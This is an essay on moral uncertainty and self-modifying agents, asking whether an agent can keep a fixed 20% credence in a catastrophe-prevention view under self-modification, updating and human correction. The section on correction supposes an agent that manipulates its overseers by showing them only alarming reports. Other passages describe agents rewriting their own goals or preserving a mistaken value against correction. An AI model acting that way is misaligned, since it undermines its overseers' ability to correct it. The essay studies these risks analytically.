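# Whether an agent keeps a fixed credence in near-term catastrophe under self-modification and repeated correction

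## The question and the ideas it rests on

An agent that is unsure which moral theory is correct can spread its credence (its degree of belief, on a scale from 0 to 1) over several theories and let each one influence what it does. Most philosophical work on such agents is about what they ought to choose. A further question is whether an agent keeps its initial division of credence if it acts over a long time, can edit its own decision procedure, and works among people who keep correcting it.

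The running example is an agent that divides its credence between two moral theories. On the catastrophe view, preventing a near-term catastrophe matters most, and on the long-run view, long-run projects matter most. The agent gives the catastrophe view 20% of its credence and the long-run view 80%, a division called its mixture. The table shows how each view scores one unit of resources spent on either kind of work. The figures and all sums that use them are invented for illustration.

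| View | Credence | Score for prevention | Score for the long-run project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe view | 20% | 100 | 0 |
| Long-run view | 80% | 5 | 10 |

The scores measure choiceworthiness, which *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defines as the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. The two views rank the options differently, and they differ even more about the stakes, which are 100 points on the catastrophe view and 5 on the long-run view. Putting both views on one scale is contested, because philosophers have no agreed way to compare a point under one theory with a point under another. The example assumes that the comparison can be made.

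This agent could leave the 0.2 stored in its memory unchanged and still stop paying for prevention altogether. Anyone who had built it to guard against near-term dangers would then feel, with some justification, that it had not kept its 20% credence at all. An unchanged number is therefore a poor test of whether the agent has kept its credence, and a better test needs some ideas from moral philosophy and the theory of self-modifying agents.

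### Moral uncertainty and the case for a mixture

Moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what matters and how much, and it can remain even when all the relevant facts are known. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Alice has £20. She can eat out, or she can pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows these facts but is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers, so she does not know whether it is permissible to eat out.

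Jill has the opposite problem, because she is uncertain only about facts. She is a physician in a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson, which opens the discussion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Her patient has a minor skin complaint, and she has no doubt that she should do what is best for him. Drug A will probably relieve the complaint without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she cannot tell which is which.

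In the running example, it is easy to confuse the agent's credence in a moral view with the probability of a catastrophe. The online essay *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* includes two questions that illustrate the difference: how likely a nuclear war is to cause human extinction, and whether the wellbeing of future generations matters morally. The agent's 20% answers a moral question, like the second of these. It is the agent's credence in the view that preventing a catastrophe matters most, and the agent could hold it while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely. In the simplest case, news about the danger changes the scores in the table but not the credences.

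An agent's builders could give it the one theory they find most plausible instead of a mixture. Kyle Bogosian (2017), whose argument appears in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023), pointed to two problems with building a machine on a single theory. First, engineers, policymakers and philosophers disagree about ethics, which makes it hard for them to cooperate on one design. Second, where disagreement is wide, any one theory is probably wrong. The second problem is less serious in the running example, because the builders think the long-run view has a four-in-five chance of being right.

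Jill's case brings in the stakes, which that argument leaves out. She ought to prescribe drug A, although she is certain that it is not the best drug for her patient, because a mistake with B or C would be much worse than the small loss from playing safe. Anyone who reasons about moral uncertainty in the same way will consider the 100 points at stake on the catastrophe view as well as its one chance in five of being right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also worried that letting a current favourite theory dictate everything leads to an extremism that is both dangerous and unstable. For example, an agent split 51 to 49 between two theories would reverse its whole conduct if two points of credence moved from one to the other.

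Brian Weatherson, Elizabeth Harman and Brian Hedden reject the project. They hold, with variations, that what an agent ought to do depends on the true moral principles and on its beliefs about the facts, not on its moral beliefs. Weatherson objects that an agent who consults its moral credences cares about rightness as such, when it should care about the people and things that matter. Harman argues that if moral beliefs did determine what one ought to do, moral ignorance would excuse wrongdoing, and she denies that it does. The usual reply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that nobody can easily find out what the true principles are, and people must decide somehow. That reply seems especially strong for someone who has to write a specification, because a designer who does not know which theory is true cannot use an instruction to build in the true one.

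Theologians were already debating how to act under moral uncertainty in the seventeenth century. Jansenists held that one should avoid any act with even a small probability of being wrong, while Jesuits allowed an act if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. The subject came back towards the end of the twentieth century, and Ted Lockhart's book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) drew sustained attention to it. In 2020, MacAskill and colleagues counted only one book and fewer than twenty articles in the modern literature that treated the topic at length.

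Bostrom (2009) sketched a moral parliament in an intervening blog post, *Moral uncertainty*. Each moral theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and vote. He offered this as a metaphor and did not think it literally correct. His illustration somewhat resembles the running example, with smaller numbers. Someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximise the sum of happiness. The delegates might agree that this person should give part of their income to research on existential risks, the issue that matters most to the utilitarian delegates, and otherwise live entirely for themselves.

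Researchers have since applied the idea to machines, where whether to fix the mixture is a practical question. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), Ecoffet and Lehman describe agents that learn by trial and reward under several moral theories at once. They assume that the credences are fixed from the start, by the designer's own beliefs or by a survey of the people concerned, and leave to later research how an agent might revise them from experience. The method in *Accounting for Context* (2026) instead adjusts the credences to the machine's circumstances. For example, consequentialist theories, which judge acts by their results, fare badly when resources are tight, so a credence obtained from simulated scenarios may be wrong for that setting. A fixed credence is therefore a design choice that needs a defence, and a builder who wants the credence to stay fixed has to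 know what could change it.

### Self-modification and correction

An agent modifies itself when it edits its own decision procedure or builds a successor with a different one. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, give the simple example of a robot that takes a soldering iron to its own circuits. The agent in the running example might instead edit a line in the file that sets its prevention budget. In both cases the agent uses its current procedure to choose among the alternatives, so whether that procedure survives depends on how it evaluates them. Everitt and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved when the possibility of such changes is harmless, which is relevant to the check on rewriting.

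Correction comes from outside the agent. One person might decide that a 20% credence in the catastrophe view is too high and set it to 10%, and the next month someone else might set it to 15%. Correction also covers signals meant to bring about such a change, such as poor ratings for the agent's spending decisions. Demski and colleagues describe an ideal in which an AI system should not want to interfere when a human approaches to modify it, and they count encouragement and manipulation as interference along with resistance. An agent that meets this standard is corrigible, meaning it has no incentive to prevent or steer correction. An agent that welcomed correction but showed its overseers only the alarming reports, so that they would raise the 20% to 30%, would not be corrigible.

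The two kinds of change can require opposite dispositions in the agent. A builder who worries about self-modification wants the agent to care enough about its mixture to leave it alone, while one who expects to have made mistakes wants the agent to let humans change it.

### Reflective consistency and reflective stability

In theories of self-modification, an agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of a successor like itself. It is reflectively stable in some respect if it would build only successors that resemble it in that respect. Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates the difference with a satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan whose expected result is good enough.

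Suppose a satisficer accepts any plan with an expected yield of at least 9 paperclips. It is reflectively consistent because it would approve building another satisficer with the same threshold, provided that it expects the copy to deliver 9. But it may well also approve building a maximiser, which always takes the plan with the highest expected yield, since a maximiser can be expected to deliver at least 9. The satisficer is therefore not reflectively stable, as it can accept a replacement that would not itself settle for 9.

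Stuart Armstrong made a stronger claim in a 2011 post, *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. He argued that a maximiser generally yields at least as much as a satisficer, so a satisficer that can improve itself can easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser. A commenter gave a small example to show that this can be the only way to reach the target.

Sally the satisficer has a target of 9 paperclips. She enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, then 10 if she turns down the 9. Sally knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, because 9 is enough, so she would average (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would hold out for the 10 and average (8 + 10)/2 = 9, which meets her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximiser.

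Other commenters objected that the result depends on whether Sally's contentment is part of what she values. If it is, a tenth paperclip is worth nothing to her, so she averages 8.5 either way and has no reason to change. Armstrong agreed, but replied that such an agent is already a maximiser, with a capped goal. His argument concerns agents that value every additional paperclip but also have a rule for when to stop. The same distinction applies to the mixture. A builder can make the 20% part of what the agent values, or add it as a restriction on an agent that values something else. Sally's stopping rule was a restriction of this second kind, and she had reason to remove it.

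Some agents fail even the weaker condition. Demski and colleagues mention causal decision theory, under which an agent chooses acts by what they will cause. In Newcomb's problem, where a predictor rewards agents it expects to pass up a sure gain, an agent using this theory would prefer to use a different one.

The paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that values only paperclips, is at the other extreme. It would build only machines that value paperclips, because any other successor would make fewer of them. Its goal is perfectly stable, but that doesn't make the goal any better, because stability preserves bad goals as well as good ones.

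Suppose an agent whose mixture gives 20% to the catastrophe view would build only successors that also give it 20%, and an otherwise identical agent at 2% would build only successors at 2%. The percentage would then be what Yudkowsky (2016) describes in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom*, a property that can take several values, each of which the agent that has it wants to keep. If the builders typed 2 when they meant 20, the agent would protect the error as carefully as it would have protected the intended number, and someone outside would have to correct it.

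### Three things that could stay fixed

The definition of stability includes the phrase "in some respect," which could mean at least three things in the running example. The agent could keep its credence of 0.2 that the catastrophe view is correct. It could keep the catastrophe view's share, meaning the part of the agent's resources or votes assigned to that view. Or it could keep the rule that connects credence to share.

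An agent's credence, its decision rule and the share of its budget that goes to prevention can each stay fixed while the others change. With a credence of 20%, the agent spends its whole budget on prevention if it maximises expected choiceworthiness, nothing if it follows only its favourite theory, and a fifth if it uses proportional shares. It could also promise prevention a fifth of the budget permanently and keep that promise after its credence has dropped to 5%. Or it could keep using proportional shares, raise its credence to 30% on hearing a good argument, and raise its spending to match, so that only the rule stays fixed. The share can change even when both the credence and the rule are fixed. Once the agent has done the cheap and effective prevention work, a further unit scores less than 100, and the agent may spend the money elsewhere if its rule depends on scores.

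A specification that tells the agent to "keep 20% on catastrophe" is therefore incomplete until it names one of the three quantities. MacAskill and colleagues remark that nothing in their book depends on the exact values of credences, but someone who wants a value to stay fixed has to say whether a drift from 20% to 19% counts as a failure.

The checks that follow cover credence, rule and share one at a time, and then how correction affects them. They are separated for convenience, since passing one check can depend on another. Demski and colleagues warn that it is not generally plausible for a desirable property to persist in isolation, because an argument that it will persist relies on other features of the agent, which must also persist. For example, an agent might keep its 20% credence while it uses one rule, but lose all reason to keep it after adopting another.

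## Deciding what the fraction measures, and what the passing of time does to it

A specification such as "keep 20% on catastrophe" may also leave open whether the 20% is the agent's credence in the catastrophe view or its forecast that a catastrophe is near. The difference becomes apparent as soon as time passes.

Suppose a year goes by without a catastrophe. Anyone who thought one was near now has some reason to doubt it. The catastrophe view, however, makes no prediction. Survival was no more likely if the catastrophe view is correct than if the long-run view is, so survival alone gives the agent no reason to move credence from one to the other. The moral 20% stays at 20%. (Some designs let the weights on the views move with the agent's forecasts, and there survival does matter.)

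The scores can still change. If a unit of prevention scores 100 points, and its score is proportional to the chance of a catastrophe in the coming year, a 40% fall in that chance lowers the score to 60.

### What a safe year does to a forecast

To see how a forecast should behave, suppose the agent considers two hypotheses about the facts, "soon" and "not soon". Under "soon", the hazard rate is 50% a year, meaning that the catastrophe has an even chance of happening in any year that begins without it. Under "not soon", the hazard rate is 1% a year. The agent starts with 20% credence in "soon" and 80% in "not soon". These figures are again invented, and this 20% is separate from the agent's 20% credence in the catastrophe view.

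The standard rule for changing credences is conditionalisation. As Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, states it, an agent that learns E should replace its old credence in each hypothesis H with its old credence in H given E:

P_new(H) = P(H | E)

Here E is the news that the world has survived the year. At the outset the agent gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.100 to "soon, and we survive" and 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792 to "not soon, and we survive". Together these make 0.892, and "soon" accounts for 0.100/0.892, or 11.2%, of it. After n safe years the credence in "soon" is

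0.2 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.2 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.8 × 0.99ⁿ)

| Safe years so far | Credence in "soon" | Chance of catastrophe in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 1.0% |

The last column averages the two hazard rates, weighted by credence. At the start it is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%, and after one safe year it is 0.112 × 50% + 0.888 × 1%, or about 6.5%. The average falls because a safe year is evidence for the hypothesis with the lower hazard rate. The world has not become safer, since the hazard rate under each hypothesis is unchanged.

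An agent that knew the hazard rate to be exactly 10.8% every year would learn nothing from surviving. It would put the chance of a catastrophe in the next year at 10.8% whether it had seen one safe year or fifty, just as a coin known to be fair is no more likely to land tails after ten heads. This agent and the uncertain one give the same forecast for the first year, but the agent with the known hazard gives the world a 32% chance of getting through ten years, while the uncertain agent gives it 72%.

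Under a constant hazard, the probability of a catastrophe in the next twelve months stays the same, but the probability of one before a fixed date falls as the date approaches. At 10.8% a year, the chance of a catastrophe within a fixed ten-year period is 68% at the beginning and 10.8% when one year is left. Someone who wants a forecast to stay constant has to say which of these it concerns.

The 20% itself should not fall if each year has a fresh 20% chance of having a 50% hazard, independent of earlier years. Surviving last year is then no evidence about this year, so the forecast remains at 10.8%. If each year has only a 50% chance of a fresh draw, and the hazard otherwise carries over, the agent should begin its second year with 15.6% credence that the hazard is high. A builder who thinks the hazard is redrawn this way can put that belief into the agent's model of the world, where later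 evidence can still count against it.

### The case against resetting to 20%

A builder who sees the agent's credence in "soon" drop from 20% to 3.1% in three years might well be uneasy, because the agent may be spending least on prevention after a long quiet period, and a first catastrophe always follows a quiet period of some length. The builder could reset the credence to 20% every New Year's Day, but the agent would then forecast a 10.8% chance of catastrophe every year, exactly as if it knew of a constant hazard, although both of its hypotheses are about a danger that persists.

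The trouble with this remedy begins with conservation of expected evidence. Under the probability rules, an agent's current credence must equal the average of its possible credences after seeing the evidence, weighted by their probabilities. In the example, the world has an 89.2% chance of surviving, which would lower the credence in "soon" to 11.2%, and a 10.8% chance of a catastrophe, which would raise it to 92.6%. The weighted average is 20%, the agent's current credence. So an unbiased agent can be nearly certain that its credence will fall, because a small, likely fall balances a large, unlikely rise.

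The reset upsets this balance. If the credence returns to 20% after survival and still goes to 92.6% after a catastrophe, the agent's average future credence is 27.8%, not the 20% it holds now. The rule also implies that an agent that updates only on evidence and whose credence has fallen to 11.2% should assign a probability of at most 56% to its credence ever reaching 20% again, whereas an annual reset makes that certain.

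There is a complication if the catastrophe would destroy the agent, since nobody would then be left to hold the 92.6%. The resetting agent is at 20% today and will be at 20% in every future it lives to see, so on a quick check it looks perfectly consistent. The quick check is a loose version of the reflection principle, which Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection* (2009), summarises as roughly the demand that current credence equal expected future credence. Bas van Fraassen's principle, as Rescorla states it, is stricter and does expose the reset:

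If P(P_new(H) = r) > 0, then P(H | P_new(H) = r) = r

Conditional on later having credence r in a claim, the agent should now have credence r in it. The resetting agent will have 20% credence in "soon" next year only if the world survives. But conditional on the world surviving, its credence in "soon" is now 11.2%, not 20%.

Reflection has well-known exceptions. Van Fraassen (1995) reports that most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens would impair his judgement. Briggs therefore limits the principle to agents that are certain they will conditionalise on true evidence. An agent that expects a reset, whether from its own code or from an overseer, cannot be certain of that, so it is right to distrust next year's 20%, and the fault behind its violation of Reflection is the reset.

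### A bet that the resetting agent loses

The reset can also cost the agent money. A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee it a loss. In a diachronic Dutch book, the bookie offers the bets at different times. David Lewis devised one against agents that plan to update in any way other than by conditionalisation, and Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* sets it out in full.

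To use it here, suppose that an inquiry will announce the true hazard rate just after New Year's Day, if the world survives that long. The bookie then does the following.

1. Today the agent sells the bookie a ticket that pays $100 if the inquiry finds for "soon". The price is $11.21, and the agent refunds it if a catastrophe comes first. The agent finds this fair, because its credence in "soon" given survival is 11.21%.
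2. The world survives the year, and the agent resets its credence to 20%. The same ticket now seems to it to be worth $20, so it buys the ticket back at that price.

The agent has received $11.21 and paid $20, so it has lost $8.79 whatever the inquiry finds. If a catastrophe comes first, the agent breaks even. Gallow calls such an arrangement a semi-Dutch book, because the agent can lose money but cannot win any.

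The bookie can turn this into a guaranteed loss by adding a side bet on survival. The agent wins $0.95 if the world survives and pays $7.84 if it does not, which is fair at the agent's own odds. Its net loss is then $7.84 either way.

After a real catastrophe, however, there may be no bookie to collect the $7.84 and no agent to pay it. In that case the side bet is useless, and the bookie is left with the semi-Dutch book. The bookie could instead take the money in advance, with the agent paying $7.84 today for a promise of $8.79 if the world survives. This bet is also fair at the agent's odds, and it again leaves the agent $7.84 worse off in both cases. It is less clear whether the agent should mind, since money may mean little to it in the last year before a catastrophe.

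Bets on the catastrophe itself are even worse, because a ticket that pays out only after the end of the world is worthless whatever the buyer's credence. Its price therefore can't be used to infer the buyer's forecast. Lewis's two bets avoid this problem because they pay out only among survivors. Settling them requires some other way to find out whether "soon" was true, so the example includes an inquiry.

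Van Fraassen used a similar series of bets to defend Reflection, a principle with obvious exceptions. If bets over time can support that principle, perhaps they prove nothing about conditionalisation either. Briggs proposed a test to separate the good arguments of this kind from the bad, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* objects that the test's standard for coherence is too high and that it misclassifies some cases of self-doubt.

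Rescorla separates the arguments for Reflection and conditionalisation differently, by what the bookie must know. Van Fraassen's bookie offers the final bet only if the agent's later credence has reached a particular value, so he must know that credence without error. If he misreads it and fails to offer the bet, the agent can come out ahead. A bookie betting against an agent that does not conditionalise doesn't need to know its later credence. In the example, he only has to know the agent's reset rule and notice that the world is still there. Rescorla leaves open whether the argument for conditionalisation succeeds, but his distinction means that the exceptions to Reflection do not count against it.

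### Objections to the betting argument

David Christensen doubts that losses spread over time show any irrationality. *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures* reports that he compares them to disagreements between peers. A bookie could take the same $8.79 from two colleagues by buying the ticket from one whose credence is 11.21% and selling it to one whose credence is 20%, and nobody would conclude that either was irrational. The paper replies that ordinary Dutch books, books spread over time and peer disagreements all arise only from uncorrected faults that set values arbitrarily, so there is no principled reason to treat only the ordinary books as failures of rationality. Even if Christensen's comparison holds for people, it seems less comforting to someone building an agent, because the agent's earlier and later selves spend from the same budget.

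Gallow raises a different objection, showing that agents that do conditionalise can also lose money for certain. In a simplified version of his case, someone is about to examine an object that is a green cube, a green sphere or a blue sphere, and she gives each possibility a credence of one third. She knows that she will learn either only that it is green or only that it is a sphere. If she learns that it is green, she rules out the blue sphere, and if she learns that it is a sphere, she rules out the green cube. Either way, her credence in the green sphere rises to a half. A bookie can therefore buy a $1 ticket on the green sphere from her for 33 cents beforehand and sell it back to her for 50 cents afterwards, whichever she learns.

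Lewis's argument assumes that the propositions an agent might learn are mutually exclusive, but here they overlap, because the object may be both green and a sphere. Gallow concludes that anyone who relies on diachronic Dutch books must accept that the right response to evidence depends on what else the agent might have learned. Conditionalisation, as philosophers usually understand it, depends only on the earlier credences and the evidence received. Some philosophers restrict the rule to cases without overlap, while Christensen rejects the idea that a rational agent is always safe from such books.

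This objection does not apply to the survival example, because survival and catastrophe exclude each other. If the catastrophe destroys the agent, the agent never learns that it happened, but the bookie cannot offer it a second bet either. The objection matters more for an agent that relies on monitoring reports, which may or may not arrive, and Gallow argues that an agent can rationally expect to be in such a position. Even so, he does not ask anyone to abandon conditionalisation, and he points to other arguments for it, such as those from symmetry and calibration, that involve no bookie and no list of what the agent might have learned.

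A more radical objection is that rationality doesn't require beliefs to change over time in any particular way. Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss hold that whether an agent is rational at a given moment depends only on its state of mind at that moment. On this view, yesterday's credence of 11.2% doesn't constrain today's, so the reset may seem permissible.

The time-slice view gives little support to keeping a fixed credence, because its defenders still need a rule for responding to evidence. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* describes two candidates. Hedden's rule starts from a single, uniquely rational set of prior credences and updates it on all the evidence the agent now has. If that prior gives "soon" 20%, an agent that remembers three safe years must now have a credence of 3.1%, the same as under conditionalisation. Christopher Meacham's rule has the agent consider what its earlier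 credences might have been, update each on its evidence, and average the results. For example, an agent that has survived one year and is evenly unsure whether it started at 20% or 10% should now have a credence of about 8.3%. Neither rule lets the agent return to 20% while it remembers the safe years.

Hedden's rule could return the agent's credence to its earlier value if someone wiped the record of those years. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that an agent should keep beliefs that its earlier evidence supported, even when its present evidence no longer supports them. In one of his cases, someone builds a perfect duplicate of himself and then becomes unsure whether he is the original. Before the duplication, he buys a ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if he once went to school, and afterward he sells it back for 60 cents. Schwarz's agent would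 keep its 3.1% credence after losing its records. The two views may differ less in practice than they seem to, because Schwarz also notes that a belief can be evidence that one once had grounds for it. Hedden's agent could treat a stored 3.1% as evidence of this kind.

Schwarz thinks that critics such as Hedden misunderstand conditionalisation. He treats it as a rule for how a state of belief should change when new information arrives, which the builder of an agent also has to decide. The rule does not tell an agent to look up its old credences and decide whether to adopt them. He defends a principle he calls "Expected News is No News", roughly that an agent should not revise its beliefs on receiving information it knew it would receive. An agent with a calendar knows when New Year's Day will arrive, so the date gives it no reason to raise its credence in "soon".

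### Whether survival tells us anything about unprecedented events

All of this assumes that a safe year is evidence against "soon". An online essay, *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, denies that safe years are much evidence about catastrophes that have never happened. Its main example is a catastrophe caused by AI. It argues that another year without one is about as probable on a theory that predicts disaster as on a theory that predicts safety. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1, and people's credences stay roughly where they started. The essay contrasts this with an asteroid impact, where routine observations of orbits are direct evidence about the danger. If the essay is right, the 20% would stay near 20% without any reset.

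In the hazard model, the credence does not stay fixed as safe years pass. The probability of surviving a year is 0.99 under "not soon" and 0.50 under "soon", so a safe year gives a likelihood ratio of 1.98 in favor of "not soon" and nearly halves the odds of "soon". The size of the update depends on how much the two hypotheses differ in the probability they give to surviving the coming year, and the catastrophe need not have happened before for the calculation to work.

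When the hazard rates differ only slightly, the essay is nearly right. If "soon" meant a hazard of 2% a year instead of 50%, the ratio would be 0.99/0.98, or about 1.01, and ten safe years would lower the credence only from 20% to 18.4%. But even then, the essay is wrong to claim that a thousand years of safe history would not outweigh the starting credences. Over that time, the yearly ratios multiply to about 25,000 to 1.

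The ratio is exactly 1 only if both hypotheses made survival so far equally likely. They can if "soon" is about a danger that has not yet begun. Suppose the hazard under "soon" is 1% a year until somebody builds a certain machine, and 50% a year afterwards. Any number of safe years before the machine exists would then leave the 20% unchanged. This fairly describes some worries about AI, and for them the essay has a point. But that point follows from when the danger is supposed to start, and would hold just as well for a catastrophe with many precedents.

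The essay's remedy is for people with rival theories to agree in advance on a precursor, an observable event that must come before the catastrophe. For a new pandemic, it might be sustained transmission between humans. They must also agree on what seeing the precursor would mean, or the same news could drive their forecasts further apart. For example, if an AI system finds many unknown software flaws, one person may conclude that the technology is advancing faster than our ability to control it, and another that the warning will lead to better regulation.

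Agreeing on a precursor makes the hazard calculation usable again. Suppose the precursor has a 50% chance of appearing within a year if "soon" is true and a 1% chance if "not soon" is true. A year without the precursor then lowers the credence in "soon" from 20% to 11.2%, as a year of survival did before, even if the chance of surviving that year is the same under both hypotheses. A builder who wants the agent's forecast to respond to evidence should therefore specify which precursors the agent should watch for and how likely each one is under each hypothesis.

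## Choosing the rule that turns credences into action

Even an agent that holds its credences in the two views at exactly 20% and 80% needs a rule for deciding how to spend its budget. Philosophers have proposed several. The table shows the results of applying four of them to the scores in the running example, and what the results would be if a unit of prevention scored 10 instead of 100 on the catastrophe view.

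| Rule | Prevention gets | Prevention would get, at a score of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising expected choiceworthiness | everything | nothing |
| My Favourite Theory | nothing | nothing |
| Property rights theory | 20% of the budget | 20% of the budget |
| Random dictator | a 20% chance of everything | a 20% chance of everything |

A builder who fixes the credence at 20% has therefore not fixed the catastrophe view's influence.

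### How the rules work

An agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness treats moral uncertainty as a gambler treats uncertainty about dice. For each option a, it multiplies each theory's score by its credence in that theory and adds up the results:

EC(a) = p₁ × CW₁(a) + p₂ × CW₂(a) + …

Here p₁ is the credence in theory 1, and CW₁(a) is the choiceworthiness of a on that theory. The expected choiceworthiness of prevention is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 5 = 24, and that of the long-run project is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8. These totals are the same for every unit of the budget, so the agent spends the whole budget on prevention. If prevention scores 10 on the catastrophe view instead of 100, the totals are 6 and 8, and the whole budget goes to the project. The two options tie at a score of 20. With the original scores, the credence could fall from 20% to just under 5% before the agent moved any money.

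The all-or-nothing result comes from the constant scores. Suppose the budget is 100 units and the catastrophe view's score for prevention instead starts at 100 and drops by one point with each unit spent. The agent then spends 80 units on prevention, stops when the score reaches 20, and gives the other 20 units to the project, which is the reverse of its credences. Lloyd points out in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* that this rule yields a split that matches the credences only by coincidence.

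My Favourite Theory is simpler. The agent does whatever ranks first on the theory it has the most credence in, so the project gets everything. This would be true even if prevention scored a million on the catastrophe view.

The result can also depend on how one counts theories. Suppose the long-run view comes in five versions, each with 16% credence, that agree about this budget but differ on other questions. The catastrophe view, at 20%, is then the favourite, so the whole budget goes to prevention even though 80% of the agent's credence still supports the project. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives a similar example, in which 90% credence in utilitarianism, split among ten varieties, loses to 10% credence in egoism.

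A variant called My Favourite Option avoids this problem by adding up the credence of all the theories that put an option first. Newberry and Ord compare the two rules using Kira, who is choosing dinner. She has 40% credence that only human welfare matters, 30% in a view that also counts pigs but not clams, 10% in a view that counts all animals, and 20% in a ban on eating pork. She orders the pork pie under My Favourite Theory and linguine with clams under My Favourite Option, since two theories with a combined 50% credence permit the linguine. If she maximised expected choiceworthiness, she would probably order the lentil curry, because the other dishes are seriously wrong under the theories that count against them.

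Lloyd's property rights theory starts from a different intuition. He describes a donor with 60% credence in a theory that favours global health charities and 40% in one that favours helping future generations. Many people would find it natural for her to divide her donations 60/40, but none of the rules above recommends that except by accident. Lloyd gets the result from an economic model:

1. Each theory has an imaginary agent, which is certain that the theory is true and has exactly its preferences.
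2. Each of these agents owns a share of the real agent's resources equal to the credence in its theory.
3. They spend their shares as they like, and may trade or make contracts with one another.
4. The real agent does whatever all their choices add up to.

In the running example, the catastrophe view's agent spends its 20% on prevention, and the long-run view's agent spends its 80% on the project. No deal between them would make both better off. In *Wheeling and dealing* (2022), Michael Plant describes a similar division of resources, which he calls internal bargaining.

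Lloyd uses a lottery for choices that cannot be divided. Each theory's agent owns a part of the line from 0 to 1 equal in length to the credence in its theory, and the owner of a randomly chosen point makes the choice. If nobody trades beforehand, this is the random dictator rule. Lloyd holds a separate lottery for each indivisible unit of a resource, so the division approaches the credences as the units become smaller. With a credence of 20%, prevention has a 33% chance of getting none of five units (0.8⁵), but it will usually get between 16 and 24 units out of 100.

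A random dictator and a 20/80 split give prevention the same amount on average. But they are very different for someone worried about a catastrophe, because under the random dictator prevention has an 80% chance of getting nothing.

### Comparing the stakes between theories

The first rule gives opposite results depending on whether prevention scores 100 or 10 on the catastrophe view, and that view may not determine which score is right. MacAskill and colleagues describe theories that measure choiceworthiness on an interval scale. On such a scale, the relative sizes of differences in choiceworthiness are fixed, but the zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for degrees Celsius. If the function CW represents the theory, so does k × CW + c for any positive k.

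A catastrophe view of this kind is the same theory whether its scores for the two options are 100 and 0 or 10 and 0. Yet dividing its scores in the table by 10 moves the whole budget from one option to the other. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, the agent also needs to know how many points under one theory equal one point under another.

MacAskill and colleagues think such rates often exist. In one of their examples, which Lloyd discusses, two forms of utilitarianism share the same account of welfare, but one counts only humans and the other counts animals too. It seems obvious to MacAskill and colleagues that saving a human life matters equally on both. Lloyd answers that the theories do not really agree about humans, because only the first forbids harming a person to benefit animals. One could just as well hold that a human life matters more on the theory that counts only humans.

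An example that Lloyd takes from Brian Hedden is harder to answer. Total utilitarianism values the sum of happiness, and average utilitarianism values happiness per person. Suppose that one unit of each counts equally, and that the world's population could grow from 6 billion to 24 billion if average happiness halved. The gain on the total view would then be 12 billion times the loss on the average view, so the average view would hardly affect the decision. An exchange rate that corrects this gives the average view too much weight in other cases, such as when adding a billion people lowers everyone's happiness by 0.1%.

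From this and the lack of any clear success, Lloyd concludes that comparisons between theories are probably impossible. That seems too strong, because some pairs of theories may be comparable even if others are not. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that the content of the theories determines how to compare them. If the catastrophe view and the long-run view value a life saved this year equally, and differ only over people born in ten thousand years, the value of that life can serve as a common unit. If one view rests on duties to people alive now and the other on total future welfare, there may be no such unit. A builder who enters 100 and 5 in the table should therefore be able to say what the two views have in common that makes those numbers comparable.

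When theories share no unit, a builder can rescale them so that each has equal influence. The simplest method sets every theory's best option to 1 and its worst to 0. Prevention then scores 0.2 and the project 0.8, so the project receives everything. With only two options, this method always picks the one favored by the theory with more credence.

The rescaled scores also change when the list of options does. Suppose the agent could also sabotage long-run projects, an option that scores 0 on the catastrophe view and −90 on the long-run view. Rescaling the long-run view to include sabotage puts prevention at 0.95 and the project at 1. Prevention then scores 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.96 overall and the project scores 0.8, so the whole budget moves to prevention, even though the agent would never choose sabotage. Newberry and Ord mention this kind of conflict with standard principles of choice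 as a general drawback of rescaling, although they report that one method, which equalises the variance of the theories' scores, looks the most promising.

Property rights theory doesn't need an exchange rate, but it also doesn't use one when one exists. If the catastrophe view's scores were a hundred times higher, its share would still be 20%. Lloyd answers this objection by arguing that a hundredfold increase makes no sense between theories. The running example assumes that it does make sense, and anyone who accepts that assumption has reason to think his theory discards information the agent ought to use.

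### The defence of My Favourite Theory, and its author's second thoughts

In 2014 Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman published a defence of My Favourite Theory. Critics usually complain that the rule ignores the stakes. In the running example, the agent's credences favour the long-run view by only 4 to 1, but under the rule it gives up 100 points on the catastrophe view to gain 5 on the long-run view, a ratio of 20 to 1.

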